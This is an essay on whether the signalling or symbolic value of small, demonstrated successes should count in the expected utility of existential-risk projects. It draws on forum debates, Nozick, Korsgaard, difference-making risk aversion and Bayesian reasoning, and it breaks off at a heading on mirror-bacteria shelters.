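# Whether the Signalling Value of a Demonstrated Success Belongs in the Expected Utility of Work on Existential Risk

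## The question and where it comes from

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Stanford Existential Risk Initiative (SERI) describes such risks as "large-scale threats which could permanently curtail humanity's future potential". People in the field mostly mean nuclear war, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers, campaigners and engineers work to lower the risk, and a handful of large funders pay for most of this work.

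Work on existential risk seldom produces a result that an outsider can see. If a treaty signed today prevents a pandemic in 2050, nobody will be able to observe the prevented pandemic. Some funders and workers therefore give extra weight to projects that can end in a small, concrete success, which they hope will attract donors and talent. Such a project aims for a marginal win, meaning a small, completed success that lowers existential risk a little or is a plausible step towards doing so. A marginal win is a demonstrated win if people outside the project can see and check it. The project's direct value is the reduction in risk that it causes by itself. Its signalling value is the value of what donors, workers and institutions do differently because they learn how it went. The question is whether the calculation of a project's worth should include signalling value as well as direct value.

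### Expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. An example comes from *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good; longtermists are those who give high priority to the long-run future.) One participant considered a project to pass a law on the training of the most advanced AI systems, put the chance of passage at 4 per cent, and guessed that the law would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. There are two outcomes, passage and failure:

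0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0 = 0.04 percentage points

That is 4 basis points, or 0.04 percentage points. If survival has a utility of 1 and catastrophe 0, the project adds 0.0004 to expected utility. The participant called the figure for the law's effect a wild estimate and added that a botched law might do harm, perhaps five percentage points of it. Replacing one with minus five in the calculation gives a loss of 20 basis points.

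Measuring utility by the level of existential risk alone is a simplification. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that maximising expected utility comes down, in practice, to minimising existential risk. *Which World Gets Saved* questions this, because the value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on what sort of world survives. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, he uses a model that discounts the value of each coming century for the risk of catastrophe, and finds that the case for reducing risk is stronger when the risk is lower. A world that escapes one danger only to meet many others has less future to save. Both doubts concern how much it is worth to reduce risk by one basis point. They apply about equally to reductions a project makes itself and to those its new supporters make later, so the two kinds of value can be measured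 in the same unit.

### Why results are slow and hard to see

The law in the example has one uncertain step between the project and its effect, but most work has many. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Longtermist EA needs more Phase 2 work*, gave a textbook on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) as an example of something useful to the world at large. A commenter on the post objected that someone would still have to take about fifty steps to get from the textbook to a saved world, or ten if the book contained a solution.

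It is also impossible to measure a project's final effect on existential risk directly. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so there is no rate to compare before and after a project, as a health charity can compare deaths from malaria. In the discussion of charity evaluators, one participant concluded that longtermist work has no concrete feedback. A biosecurity researcher who looks for new pathogens in genetic sequencing data disagreed, replying that teams can test a project's earlier steps. The researcher's examples were measuring how much of a virus shows up in the data when a given share of people carry it, and checking whether the method finds a known pathogen without using any data specific to it.

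The first participant conceded part of this, but said that such tests measure proxies. To estimate how much better detection lowers existential risk, one still has to guess how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from a known pathogen, how often a better method would catch a threat that others would miss, and how much an early warning would help. This seems right. A marginal win can establish whether a team has completed a step, but the effect of that step on existential risk remains an estimate.

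### Requests for a legible achievement

In the early 2020s, users of the Effective Altruism Forum began asking for examples of achievements in reducing existential risk that were legible, meaning easy for a non-specialist to recognise as real and significant. One asker proposed a strict test, which was that a layman should be able to look at a project for ten seconds and see that it matters. The asker could point to growth in the field's workforce and funding, and to clearer concepts, but felt that these were precursors to real work. Plenty of global health projects passed the test.

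Another asker wanted examples for a sceptical friend who doubted that anyone can improve the long-run future by deliberately looking for ways to reduce existential risk. That wording excluded people who had lowered the risk by meaning well and being in the right place. It also excluded the achievement of getting many people to think about the subject. When somebody asked what the examples were for, the asker said they were for staying motivated, forming accurate beliefs about whether the work is tractable, and advocating for it. An example that suits one of these purposes may not suit another, since it could win over the friend and still be poor evidence that the work is tractable.

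Forum users offered quite a few candidates. On AI, they named the safety teams at the major laboratories, interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, and the earlier adoption of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's behaviour to train it. On policy, they named a passage on the risks of artificial general intelligence in Britain's National AI Strategy, and a United Nations report of September 2021 that borrowed longtermist language. Others pointed to research on feeding people through a nuclear winter with seaweed, leaf protein or protein made from natural gas. One man had worked on an Air Force contract, training neural networks to tell earthquakes from secret nuclear tests. He had done this before he heard of effective altruism, and was unsure whether his part had strengthened any deterrent.

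Neither asker was satisfied. The one with the sceptical friend could not tell whether the AI items had reduced risk, because they had heard that some knowledgeable people thought technical safety work could not yet achieve much. The one with the ten-second test accepted most of the arguments about AI risk but still felt unable to judge how much the training method mattered. If a sympathetic and well-read person cannot judge an achievement, it is hardly legible. A commenter described the pattern well, saying that the movement had visible successes whose link to existential risk was unclear, such as a highly cited covid paper in *Science*, and field-building work that outsiders could not assess. It had not yet achieved an important treaty or a national ban on research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

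A project deserves credit only for the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* applied this test to several claimed achievements in AI safety. Companies that want to sell a reliable product have their own reasons to study rogue behaviour and the inner workings of models. The Australian government's interest in an AI safety institute seemed, from its public statements, to come more from concern about faked pornography and lost jobs than about extinction. Another forum user counted eight of eleven listed AI achievements as gains in the movement's power, with no clear gain in safety. One participant thought it unclear whether the overall effect was even positive, since publicity about AI risk may have helped to found the AI laboratories.

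*What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research*, a narrower question about AI safety research alone, also drew a tentative answer. One respondent pointed to possible later benefits, including a modest chance that interpretability work would one day detect a serious problem in a trained model and cause people to change course. The respondent also expected the make-up of alignment teams and the governance of laboratories to matter a good deal, but thought these were harder to trace to safety research.

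The most common defence was that the field is young. One forum user argued that movements often begin with a period in which awareness and numbers grow, and that most longtermists had not yet reached positions senior enough to change policy. The user thought it unreasonable to infer from a slow start that they never would. Someone else compared the situation to the early days of GiveWell, which evaluates mainly global health charities and also had to search hard for good projects.

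A sceptic answered that concern for the long-run future had been part of effective altruism almost from the beginning, and that many of its leaders shared it. The sceptic added that people who justify their work by a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe this century, but cannot measure how their work changes that figure, should at least reconsider their approach. The defender replied that nobody could measure this, and that it was enough to make the modest claims that the risk is not negligible and that people can meaningfully reduce it.

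The field's youth explains why there might be no results yet, but it gives no reason to expect any, and the explanation becomes less convincing every year. The comparison with GiveWell also omits, as the person who made it admitted, that GiveWell's search succeeded because of experiments and feedback, which people working on the far future don't have. So the defender's second modest claim, that people can meaningfully reduce the risk, is still open, and a demonstrated success would bear directly on it.

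### A comment about shelters

In June 2022, *Apply to join SHELTER Weekend this August* (Becker et al., 2022) invited applications for a retreat in Oxford. Participants would work out what it would take to build civilisational shelters, refuges that could help people survive or rebuild after a global catastrophe, and perhaps start an organisation for that purpose. One comment under the invitation contains most of the reasoning this report examines.

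The commenter gave four reasons for supporting the event. Only one concerned the shelters themselves, which might be an important part of the defence against existential risk. Another was that the weekend might serve as a model for founding organisations around an already defined project. The other two were about track record. Practical work would send a signal to people who like implementing things, teach the community how to build in the real world, and make the community more credible than theorising alone would. If a shelter project with a straightforward causal path to lowering existential risk succeeded, it would also add to the list of legible achievements and so strengthen the case for other projects of high expected value.

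Of these benefits, learning how to build things makes later projects go better even if no outsider hears of the first one, while believability and a longer list of achievements help only by changing what other people think and do. The comment also contains an easily overlooked condition, "if successfully executed". A participant later wrote up the weekend's discussions in a 47-page report, which is far from a completed shelter. Interest in the idea continued, and in December 2024 the EA Forum's *Existential risk* page listed a post estimating that the materials for a shelter against mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, would cost perhaps $10,000 a person.

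The commenter took the term "phase 2 work" from Cotton-Barratt. In Phase 1 a community acquires resources and works out what to do; in Phase 2 it spends the resources on doing it. Cotton-Barratt's test for Phase 2 work was whether its effects would still be good for the world if the whole community disappeared. By that test he put Phase 2 at less than 10 per cent of longtermist effort, which he thought too low. He gave several reasons for doing more of it, including better feedback, the chance that the deadline for crucial work will come early, and bringing in people "attracted by demonstrated wins". He did not estimate how many people that might be.

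### The argument in five premises

Other writers have made similar claims for other kinds of work. *AI coordination needs clear wins* (2022) argues that American presidents who get bills through Congress find the next bills easier to pass, and that the same should hold for small agreements to cooperate between the big AI laboratories. It rejects the idea that people should save their influence for the moment of greatest need. *Winning is underrated in grassroots movements* argues that people prefer to join a movement with momentum, so one victory helps a protest campaign recruit for the next. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, already reasons this way in public. Its impact report for 2025 presents its work with British politicians as a "proof of concept" for the United States, Canada and Germany.

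Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. A win is evidence that work on existential risk can succeed.
2. Trying for a win therefore has positive signalling value in expectation.
3. Donors and talented people respond to the signal.
4. Their response lowers existential risk.
5. The calculation of the project's expected utility does not already include this effect.

So, the argument concludes, one should add signalling value to the project's expected utility.

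Each premise can fail on its own. The forum threads give reason to doubt the first, since a finished project may show that a team is competent without showing that any risk has gone down. The step from the first to the second ignores failed attempts, and *AI coordination needs clear wins* itself warns that a failed attempt reduces influence. The third is a claim about behaviour, and the forum writers mostly argue that it is plausible and give a few examples. The fourth fails if the field cannot use more money to lower risk. In the discussion of charity evaluators, one participant guessed that at least the top fifth or so of longtermist organisations would very likely find funding anyway, although another thought that money was becoming scarcer. The fifth depends on what the estimate of expected utility already includes. A funder who valued the shelter project partly for the engineers it would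 attract has already counted some of its signalling value.

The conclusion can also mean two things. The weak claim is that a win's effects on other people are consequences like any others, so an estimate that leaves them out is incomplete. The strong claim is that a win has extra value of its own, beyond the risk it removes and anything people do on hearing of it. Suppose a shelter lowers existential risk by 1 basis point, and news of it brings in people whose work lowers the risk by 2 more. The shelter is then worth 3 basis points on the weak claim and more than 3 on the strong claim. If the news never gets out, the shelter is worth 1 basis point on the weak claim and still more than 1 on the strong claim.

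The five premises support only the weak claim, because they all depend on what donors and workers do. Anyone who accepts expected utility as the standard should grant the weak claim in principle, and can then disagree only about the effect's size and direction and whether the estimate already includes it. The strong claim needs a reason to value a success that has no further effects, and none of the premises provides one.

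## Intrinsic, instrumental and symbolic value

One could support the strong claim by saying that a win's signalling value is intrinsic, so the win has it whether or not anyone reacts.

A thing has intrinsic value if it is good in itself, and instrumental value if it is good because of what it leads to. Most people would say that freedom from toothache is good in itself. A bus ticket to the dentist is good only as a means to that freedom, so it is worthless if the dentist is closed. In the early twentieth century the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing for intrinsic value by imagining the thing existing entirely by itself and asking whether it would still be good.

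In *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that the usual contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value mixes up two distinctions. The first is between intrinsic value, which comes from the thing itself, and extrinsic value, which comes from something else. The second is between final value, which a thing has when people value it as an end, and instrumental value, which it has when they value it as a means. The opposite of instrumental value is therefore final value, and a thing can have final value that is extrinsic. One of Korsgaard's examples is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which someone may treasure for its own sake, although it would be an odd thing to treasure in a world without cooking. The philosopher Shelly Kagan later gave the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. People may value that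 pen as an end because of its history, and they would not value an identical pen in the same way.

A more careful version of the strong claim is that people might value the first real success against existential risk as an end, because of its place in history, as they value the pen. That may be so, but this would not be signalling value.

### An unheard-of win and a false report

The following two cases are hypothetical. In the first, a team finds and repairs a flaw in the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which lowers existential risk by 1 basis point. The team works in secret because publicity would show attackers where to look, and its members never find out whether the repair mattered. No donor gives more, no engineer changes jobs, and the team carries on as before. The success has a direct value of 1 basis point and a signalling value of zero.

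In the other case, a charity announces that it has persuaded every large maker of synthetic DNA to adopt better screening. Everybody believes the announcement, but no company has changed anything, so the direct value is zero. Donors who read the news still give more to biosecurity, and a few dozen scientists move into the field. Suppose their work lowers existential risk by half a basis point. Strictly speaking, nobody can learn something false, but these people have responded just as they would have to a true report. Their response has the same value, so this case has signalling value without a win.

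The response could also do harm. If a government dropped its plan to regulate DNA orders because it thought the companies had solved the problem, and this raised the risk by 1 basis point, the false report would have a signalling value of minus one half. Even a positive value would not be an argument for issuing the report, because a full calculation would have to include the chance that the lie would be exposed, and many people think it is wrong to lie to donors whatever the lie achieves.

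The signalling value of a win is extrinsic in Korsgaard's terms, because it comes from what people believe and do. If it were intrinsic to the win, the secret repair would have it and the false announcement would not. Signalling value is also instrumental, since nobody wants donors to give more to biosecurity as an end in itself. The phrase "intrinsic signalling value" is therefore confused, because a signal's value lies in what happens after somebody receives it.

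Signalling value does not matter less for being instrumental, since direct value is instrumental too. People want better DNA screening for the sake of the lives it may protect. The two kinds of value differ only in their causal routes. Signalling value depends on other people's beliefs and choices, so it can fail at more points, which is a reason to estimate it cautiously rather than leave it out.

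### Nozick's symbolic utility

The best case for valuing a win beyond all its effects appeals to what the win stands for rather than to signalling. The American philosopher Robert Nozick developed this idea in his 1991 lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, and in a 1993 book, *The Nature of Rationality*. The lectures start from the way people resist temptation. When a dieter adopts the rule "never eat snacks between meals", one snack comes to stand for all the snacks the rule forbids, so eating it seems as bad as eating them all.

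Part of the explanation is causal, since someone who breaks a rule once is more likely to break it again. Nozick thought another part is symbolic. On the standard view, an act takes on the utility of the situations it may bring about, but he proposed that it can also take on the utility of situations it merely symbolises. For him, the clearest sign of this is that people keep doing something despite strong evidence that it does not have the effect they claim for it. He suggested that one might see certain measures against drugs in this way, as symbols of reducing drug use.

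One of Nozick's examples is a miner trapped underground. People will spend heavily on a rescue, although the same money might save more lives if it went on preventing accidents. Nozick noted that some writers trace this to what a rescue means, since the miner is a known person in danger, whereas the people saved by prevention are statistics. Work on existential risk is an extreme form of prevention, and nobody can point to a particular person it has rescued. A completed shelter might serve as a similar symbol. To the people who built it, it could stand for humanity taking charge of its own survival, even if they never told anyone about it.

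Nozick gave several reasons for taking such meanings seriously. People would find it hard to say what they wanted if they had to leave out everything symbolic. They might say wealth or comfort, but wealth may appeal partly because it stands for success, and comfort partly because it recalls a mother's care. Ethical conduct also has a symbolic side, since one of a person's reasons for treating others with respect can be that doing so places her on the side of what is valuable. He also imagined an opponent who insists that what actually occurs is what ultimately matters, and asked why it should count for more than everything else.

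Nozick's case for symbolic value is much less persuasive for existential risk, where other people's lives are at stake, than for a romantic gesture, one of his own examples. A funder who chooses a symbolically rich project over one that would lower the risk further may gain something, but the people who bear the extra risk do not. The person who receives a romantic gesture, by contrast, shares in its meaning.

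#### The decision-value formula

Nozick added symbolic utility to a formula he had first built for a puzzle called Newcomb's Problem. A being that is very good at predicting choices offers a player two boxes, and she can take both or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the being predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The being has already filled the boxes, so taking both always gets her $1,000 more than taking only the second. Yet players who take only the second box nearly always find the million in it.

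Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because it values an act only by what the act causes. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that the player performs the act, and so recommends taking only one box. If the being is right 99 per cent of the time and utility is proportional to money, evidential reasoning favours taking one box as long as the other contains less than $980,000.

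Nozick observed that few people follow either argument all the way. Those who take both boxes become uneasy when the first contains only $1, and those who take one become uneasy when the first contains $900,000. He concluded that both ways of reasoning have some legitimate force, and proposed that a person should choose the act with the greatest decision-value, DV:

DV(A) = W<sub>c</sub> × CEU(A) + W<sub>e</sub> × EEU(A)

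CEU is the causally expected utility of act A, and EEU is its evidentially expected utility. The weights W<sub>c</sub> and W<sub>e</sub> express how much force each kind of reasoning has for the person choosing. In the book, Nozick made decision-value a weighted sum of three terms by adding symbolic utility, SU, with its own weight:

DV(A) = W<sub>c</sub> × CEU(A) + W<sub>e</sub> × EEU(A) + W<sub>s</sub> × SU(A)

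Signalling value already belongs in the causal term, because the project causes other people to hear of it and they respond. The symbolic term is meant for something else. Take again the shelter that is worth 1 basis point by itself and 3 once the news brings people in. Suppose the causal and evidential figures agree, every weight is one half, and what the shelter stands for matters to its funder as much as 2 basis points would. Its decision-value is then

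0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4

If the news never gets out, the figure is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2

Both figures are higher than the shelter's effect on risk, as the strong claim requires.

#### Objections

The example also shows a weakness in the theory, which does not determine the 2 basis points or the weight of one half. A funder who preferred the shelter for any reason could choose figures that ranked it first. Nozick wrote that a detailed theory was still to come. He assumed that an act cannot have more symbolic utility than the situation it symbolizes, but he did not know how much utility passes from the situation to the act, whether some is lost when the connection is indirect, or which symbols carry utility at all.

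He also raised a puzzle about compulsive hand-washing, which may symbolise removing guilt. If washing always has this meaning, and freedom from guilt is always worth a great deal, it is hard to see why anyone who washes for this reason ever stops. One of his answers was that a symbolic act lets a person express an attitude, and that the chance to do so is worth less to someone who has just done it. If so, a movement's first shelter would have more symbolic value than its tenth, and a funder could not assign the same symbolic value to each successive project.

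Nozick also worried about cases in which an act means so much to people that they do it despite terrible consequences. He advised them to look for another act that is almost as satisfying as a symbol but does less damage, and to keep symbolic connections separate from causal ones. Both pieces of advice are awkward for someone who wants to count symbolic utility when budgeting for existential risk. A funder who wants a symbol could build a monument more cheaply than a second-best shelter. Keeping the two connections separate is especially hard in this field because nobody can measure a project's final effect, so a funder who mistakes one for the other has little evidence with which to discover the error.

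The theory does not support the strong claim in its original wording either. According to Nozick, symbolic utility does not obey an expected-value formula. A one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal need not have one tenth of the goal's symbolic utility, and may have none, because a slim chance may not symbolise the goal even partly. This was one of his reasons for giving symbolic utility a separate term. So even someone who accepts the whole theory should count the symbolic value of a win as a separate term in decision-value, alongside expected utility, rather than multiplying it by the probability of success and adding it to the other benefits.

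### Why a full description leaves nothing to add

A more conservative way to handle both signals and symbols is to describe the outcomes more fully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, orthodox expected utility theory holds that a person facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability or value. The theory is a minimal account of rationality that does not address which desires are appropriate, so it puts no limit on what an outcome may include. An outcome is everything that would be the case and that the person cares about.

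The description of an outcome can easily include signalling effects. "The shelter is finished" is a very incomplete description. A fuller one is "the shelter is finished, the newspapers report it, forty engineers join the field, and their work lowers the risk by another 2 basis points". Once the funder has assigned a utility to that outcome, the utility already includes the effect of the engineers' work, and adding a separate value for signalling would count it twice.

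Symbolic value can go in as well, if the funder really cares about it. Suppose a project succeeds with probability p. Success has utility u<sub>1</sub>, failure has utility u<sub>2</sub>, and merely undertaking the project has a symbolic value of s to the funder, whichever way it turns out. The funder undertakes the project in both outcomes, so s belongs to both:

p × (u<sub>1</sub> + s) + (1 − p) × (u<sub>2</sub> + s) = p × u<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p) × u<sub>2</sub> + s

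The right-hand side is ordinary expected utility plus a symbolic term. Adding s afterwards gives the same total as including it from the start, so the funder must count s exactly once. If only a success has symbolic value, s appears in the first bracket alone and the total rises by p × s.

Nozick could reply that this does not cover all his cases. He thought that certainty itself has symbolic utility, so that going from a 90 per cent chance to a sure thing means more to people than going from 80 to 90. To include this in the outcome, one would have to describe it as "a success that was certain beforehand" and treat it as different from the same success after a gamble. That is possible, but if the description of an outcome may mention the odds that led to it, almost any pattern of choices will count as maximising expected utility, and the theory will no longer rule much out. Nozick's separate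 term has the advantage of showing plainly where the extra value comes from.

This dispute is largely about bookkeeping, and neither method creates a value that the funder did not already hold. The more important choice is what the utilities measure. If they measure only existential risk, symbolic value does not affect the total. A funder who also wants symbolic value has a second aim, and should be able to say how much risk she would accept for it.

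A funder's choice between projects can show roughly how much she values a project's meaning. Suppose one project would produce an object she finds deeply meaningful and lower the risk of extinction by 1 basis point, while another would produce no such object but lower the risk by 1.2 basis points. Nobody else will hear of either project. If she picks the first, she is treating its meaning as worth at least 0.2 basis points of extinction risk. With about eight billion people alive, that amounts to 160,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later.

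### A taste for sure small wins

Apart from any signalling or symbolic value, a funder may also favour small, achievable wins because she hates the thought that her money did nothing. This attitude is easy to confuse with a belief in signalling value because it often leads to the same choice, but it is the funder's own preference and doesn't depend on anyone else seeing the success.

Economists call people risk averse about a quantity if they prefer a sure amount of it to a gamble with the same average. Someone risk averse about money would rather have $100 than an even chance of $50 or $150. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to doing good. Difference-making risk aversion is risk aversion about how much better the world is than it would have been had the person done nothing. This differs from risk aversion about the state of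 the world itself, which might well strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes.

They illustrated its appeal with two donors who each have $1,000. Mustafa is choosing between a charity that hands out bednets against malaria and one that treats children for worms. He thinks each has a 50 per cent chance of doing no net good in the long run. Splitting the money might reduce the chance that he achieves nothing to 25 per cent, and he is tempted to do so although he thinks the bednets are slightly better on average. Evie believes that her money would do the most good in expectation by reducing the risk of extinction. But the chance that her $1,000 decides whether humanity survives is perhaps one in a trillion trillion, so she leans towards global health.

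The best defence of Evie appeals to meaning in life. If she pays for bednets and children survive, she has done something significant, but if she pays for research on extinction and it makes no difference, in a sense her sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues thought many donors feel this way. They objected that such preferences conflict with benevolence, by which they meant preferring whatever is better for the world, but they did not claim that every such preference is immoral.

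They made the objection precise with a coin toss. An agent chooses between options A and B, and the goodness of the world depends on her choice and on how the coin lands. The figures below follow their case, with a bonus of 5 for option B when the coin lands tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World if she does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| World if she chooses A | 20 | 10 |
| World if she chooses B | 10 | 25 |
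| Difference made by A | 10 | 10 |
| Difference made by B | 0 | 25 |

Option A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20 units of goodness, and option B gives it an even chance of 10 or 25. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness, and only B can exceed 20, which means that B stochastically dominates A. A person concerned only with the world should choose B.

An agent who is averse to risk in the difference she makes can easily choose A. Suppose her utility is the square root of that difference. A gives her √10, about 3.16, for certain. B gives her an even chance of 0 or √25, which averages 2.5. With this utility function she would go on choosing A for any bonus below 20. (A footnote in the working paper puts the limit at 2.5, but the paper's own table implies 20.)

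B's payoffs resemble those of work on existential risk. B does nothing if the coin lands heads, when the world is all right anyway, and a great deal if it lands tails, when the world would otherwise be at zero. A shelter also does nothing unless there is a catastrophe. The agent marks B down for being useless in the good case, although that is when the world least needs her help.

The attitude can also cause trouble between funders. In another of the paper's examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, assumed here to equal half a life, so its net benefit is 1.5 lives. A risky project has an even chance of saving four lives or none, and if both men choose one, exactly one of the two will succeed. With square-root utility, each man prefers the safe project, because its utility is √1.5, or about 1.22,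 while the risky project's expected utility is half of √4, or 1. Together they achieve 3 lives' worth of good, but they would have been certain to save four people if both had chosen risky projects.

Greaves and colleagues took this as further evidence that the attitude is not benevolent. They considered the objection that benevolent people also fail to coordinate, as when two friends who want to have lunch together go to different restaurants because each is wrong about where the other will go. They replied that one can blame such failures on a false belief or a missing phone call, whereas Rio and Renzo know everything relevant and still choose the worse pair of projects. They admitted that this argument is not conclusive. The coin toss argument seems stronger, since it involves only one person and needs no theory of how a group should behave.

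On meaning in life, they answered that a donor who looks for meaning in benevolence can hardly find it in preferences that work against benevolence. A donor might still prefer small wins because she wants to be remembered or simply likes to finish things, but she can then no longer claim that this preference is a way of lowering existential risk.

#### How sure is a sure win?

Evie's case illustrates a further difficulty for existential risk. Of two hypothetical projects, one is certain to lower the risk by 1 basis point. The other has a 10 per cent chance of lowering it by 12 basis points and otherwise does nothing, so its expected reduction is 1.2 basis points. The certain project looks like the natural choice for a funder who cannot bear to have made no difference.

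But a reduction of 1 basis point gives the project only one chance in 10,000 of deciding whether humanity survives; otherwise, the outcome is the same as it would have been without the project. The long shot has 1.2 chances in 10,000. If the funder wants to make the difference between survival and catastrophe, either project will almost certainly fail to do so, but the long shot is more likely to succeed. Her aversion to making no difference therefore gives her no reason to choose the small win.

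It does so only if she counts completing the step as making a difference. She can be nearly certain that a shelter will be finished or an agreement signed, but not that either will matter. This helps explain why small wins are so satisfying in a field with little feedback, and why that satisfaction is a poor guide to how much a project has reduced risk.

One can often tell a taste for demonstrated wins from a belief in their signalling value by imagining that someone else gets the credit. Greaves and colleagues described a woman named Jacinta who wants to be the one to save a drowning child, so she jumps into the pond before Abdullah, who is better placed to rescue the child, has the chance. If a funder wants a demonstrated win because it will bring engineers into the field, she should be just as pleased when another funder pays for it. If she is disappointed, the engineers were not her only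 reason. Similarly, a funder who would still choose the small win knowing that nobody else would ever hear of it is not choosing it for its signalling value.

#### What Rethink Priorities found

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, has examined how much these attitudes matter in practice. Its *Causes and uncertainty* introduces a series of reports on alternatives to maximising expected value and distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion. People may give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes for the world, they may be averse to making no difference or making things worse, or they may dislike bets whose probabilities they do not know (ambiguity aversion).

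Of the three kinds of caution, putting weight on the worst outcomes tends to favour work on existential risk, because extinction is so bad. The other two tend to favour global health, where the benefits are smaller but much more certain. Knowing only that a funder is cautious is therefore not enough to determine which projects she should prefer.

Hayley Clatterbuck, a philosopher at Rethink Priorities, summarised the results in a conference talk, *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). Her colleague Laura Duffy had modelled a range of hypothetical projects against existential risk, counting only benefits over the next 120 to 180 years. In one scenario, a project had a 20 per cent chance of affecting the risk, and any effect had a 55 per cent chance of being good. The project therefore had an 11 per cent chance of doing good, a 9 per cent chance of doing harm, and an 80 per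 cent chance of doing nothing.

Riskier projects of this kind quickly came out worse than doing nothing once the model included aversion to making no difference or to ambiguity. Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the good effect is worth 1 unit and the harm is half as large. The expected value is

0.11 × 1 − 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.065

If the funder counts any harm she causes as two and a half times as bad as it is, the second term grows to 0.1125 and the total falls just below zero. This illustration is much simpler than Duffy's models, but it shows how a project with a narrow margin between help and harm can fail under a fairly mild aversion to causing harm. Projects with less risk of backfiring did far better under risk aversion, and some did very well.

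Clatterbuck also assessed how some real types of work would fare, warning that this part was speculative. Protective equipment and air filtration did well because their effects are predictable, they are unlikely to backfire, and they are useful even if no extinction-level pandemic occurs. Searching for dangerous viruses, or engineering them to prepare vaccines, might have enormous expected value but did badly because the information could fall into the wrong hands.

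Air filtration could also produce a demonstrated success, since people can count infections in buildings with and without it. A funder who prefers sure results and a funder who hopes to attract donors might both choose it, and an observer could not tell their reasons from the choice alone. Neither funder needs an unusual attitude to avoid the search for viruses, because a serious chance of making a catastrophe more likely already lowers a project's expected value.

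These results depend on assumed probabilities, so they show what follows from each attitude but not that anyone ought to adopt it. Clatterbuck said that she had briefly found difference-making risk aversion plausible and was now less inclined towards it, though the work had made her more averse to ambiguity.

At the end of the talk, an audience member asked about a form of signalling value: whether a portfolio of causes should give weight to how it looks and whom it attracts, since many effective altruists first joined because of global health and took up existential risk later. Clatterbuck called this a really hard philosophical question. She said that much of the public is risk averse and finds such attitudes intuitive, which might be a reason to explore them. This gives a funder whose only aim is to lower existential risk a reason to account for other people's risk aversion without adopting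 it. If potential donors give only where they can see a sure result, the funder should include that in its estimate of a win's signalling value.

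## What a small success shows about the work

The first premise of the argument for signalling value is that a project's success is evidence that work on existential risk can succeed. Donors who give only when they can see a sure result assume this too. How far the premise holds depends on what the project has established.

An output, such as a finished shelter, is the easiest thing to establish. A project may also have an intermediate result, such as air that stays clean inside the shelter when the air outside is full of dust. Donors ultimately want existential risk to fall, but nobody can observe that. Andrew Snyder-Beattie ran the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy. When he was a guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the host said that Snyder-Beattie's team had a plan it thought could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. Anyone can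 count the masks and air filters that such a plan produces, but the reduction in risk would still be an estimate if governments carried out every part of the plan.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule tells a person how much a piece of evidence should change her confidence in a hypothesis. In its odds form it reads

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1 and 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. Her prior odds are her odds before she sees the evidence, and her posterior odds are her odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change her odds.

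Suppose a team builds a shelter that passes an air test. Before the test, a funder thought the team was 50 per cent likely to be competent. She believes a competent team would have an 80 per cent chance of passing and an incompetent one a 10 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is 8, so her odds that the team is competent should rise from 1:1 to 8:1, or about 89 per cent.

She also gave a 10 per cent chance that the project lowers existential risk by a worthwhile amount. That depends mostly on things the test does not measure, such as whether the catastrophe ever comes and whether the survivors can feed themselves. She therefore thinks the team had a 54 per cent chance of passing if the project does lower the risk by that much, and a 44 per cent chance if it does not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which raises her confidence from 10 to 12 per cent.

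A small success can be strong evidence that the team is good but only weak evidence that the risk has fallen. It is strong evidence of lower risk only if the team would have been unlikely to succeed without lowering the risk, and few small successes meet that condition.

### The mirror-bacteria shelter

The proposal for shelters against mirror bacteria is a useful case because it includes a price, a physical target and a claim about existential risk. It appeared on the EA Forum in December 2024 as *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as ~$10,000/person* and on LessWrong, a related forum, as *Last Line of Defense*.

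Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. None exists yet, but experts think one could within the next few decades, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a report by the research organisation RAND. Immune systems might not detect such a bacterium and predators might be unable to eat it, so it could spread through soil, water and air. Scientists have publicly warned against creating one.

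The proposed shelter is an inflatable plastic room. A fan draws air through several filters in a row and keeps the pressure inside higher than outside, so air leaks out rather than in through any small hole. Strong gusts of wind can overcome this pressure, so the room is meant to stand inside a larger building such as a garage or barn.

#### Fourteen logs

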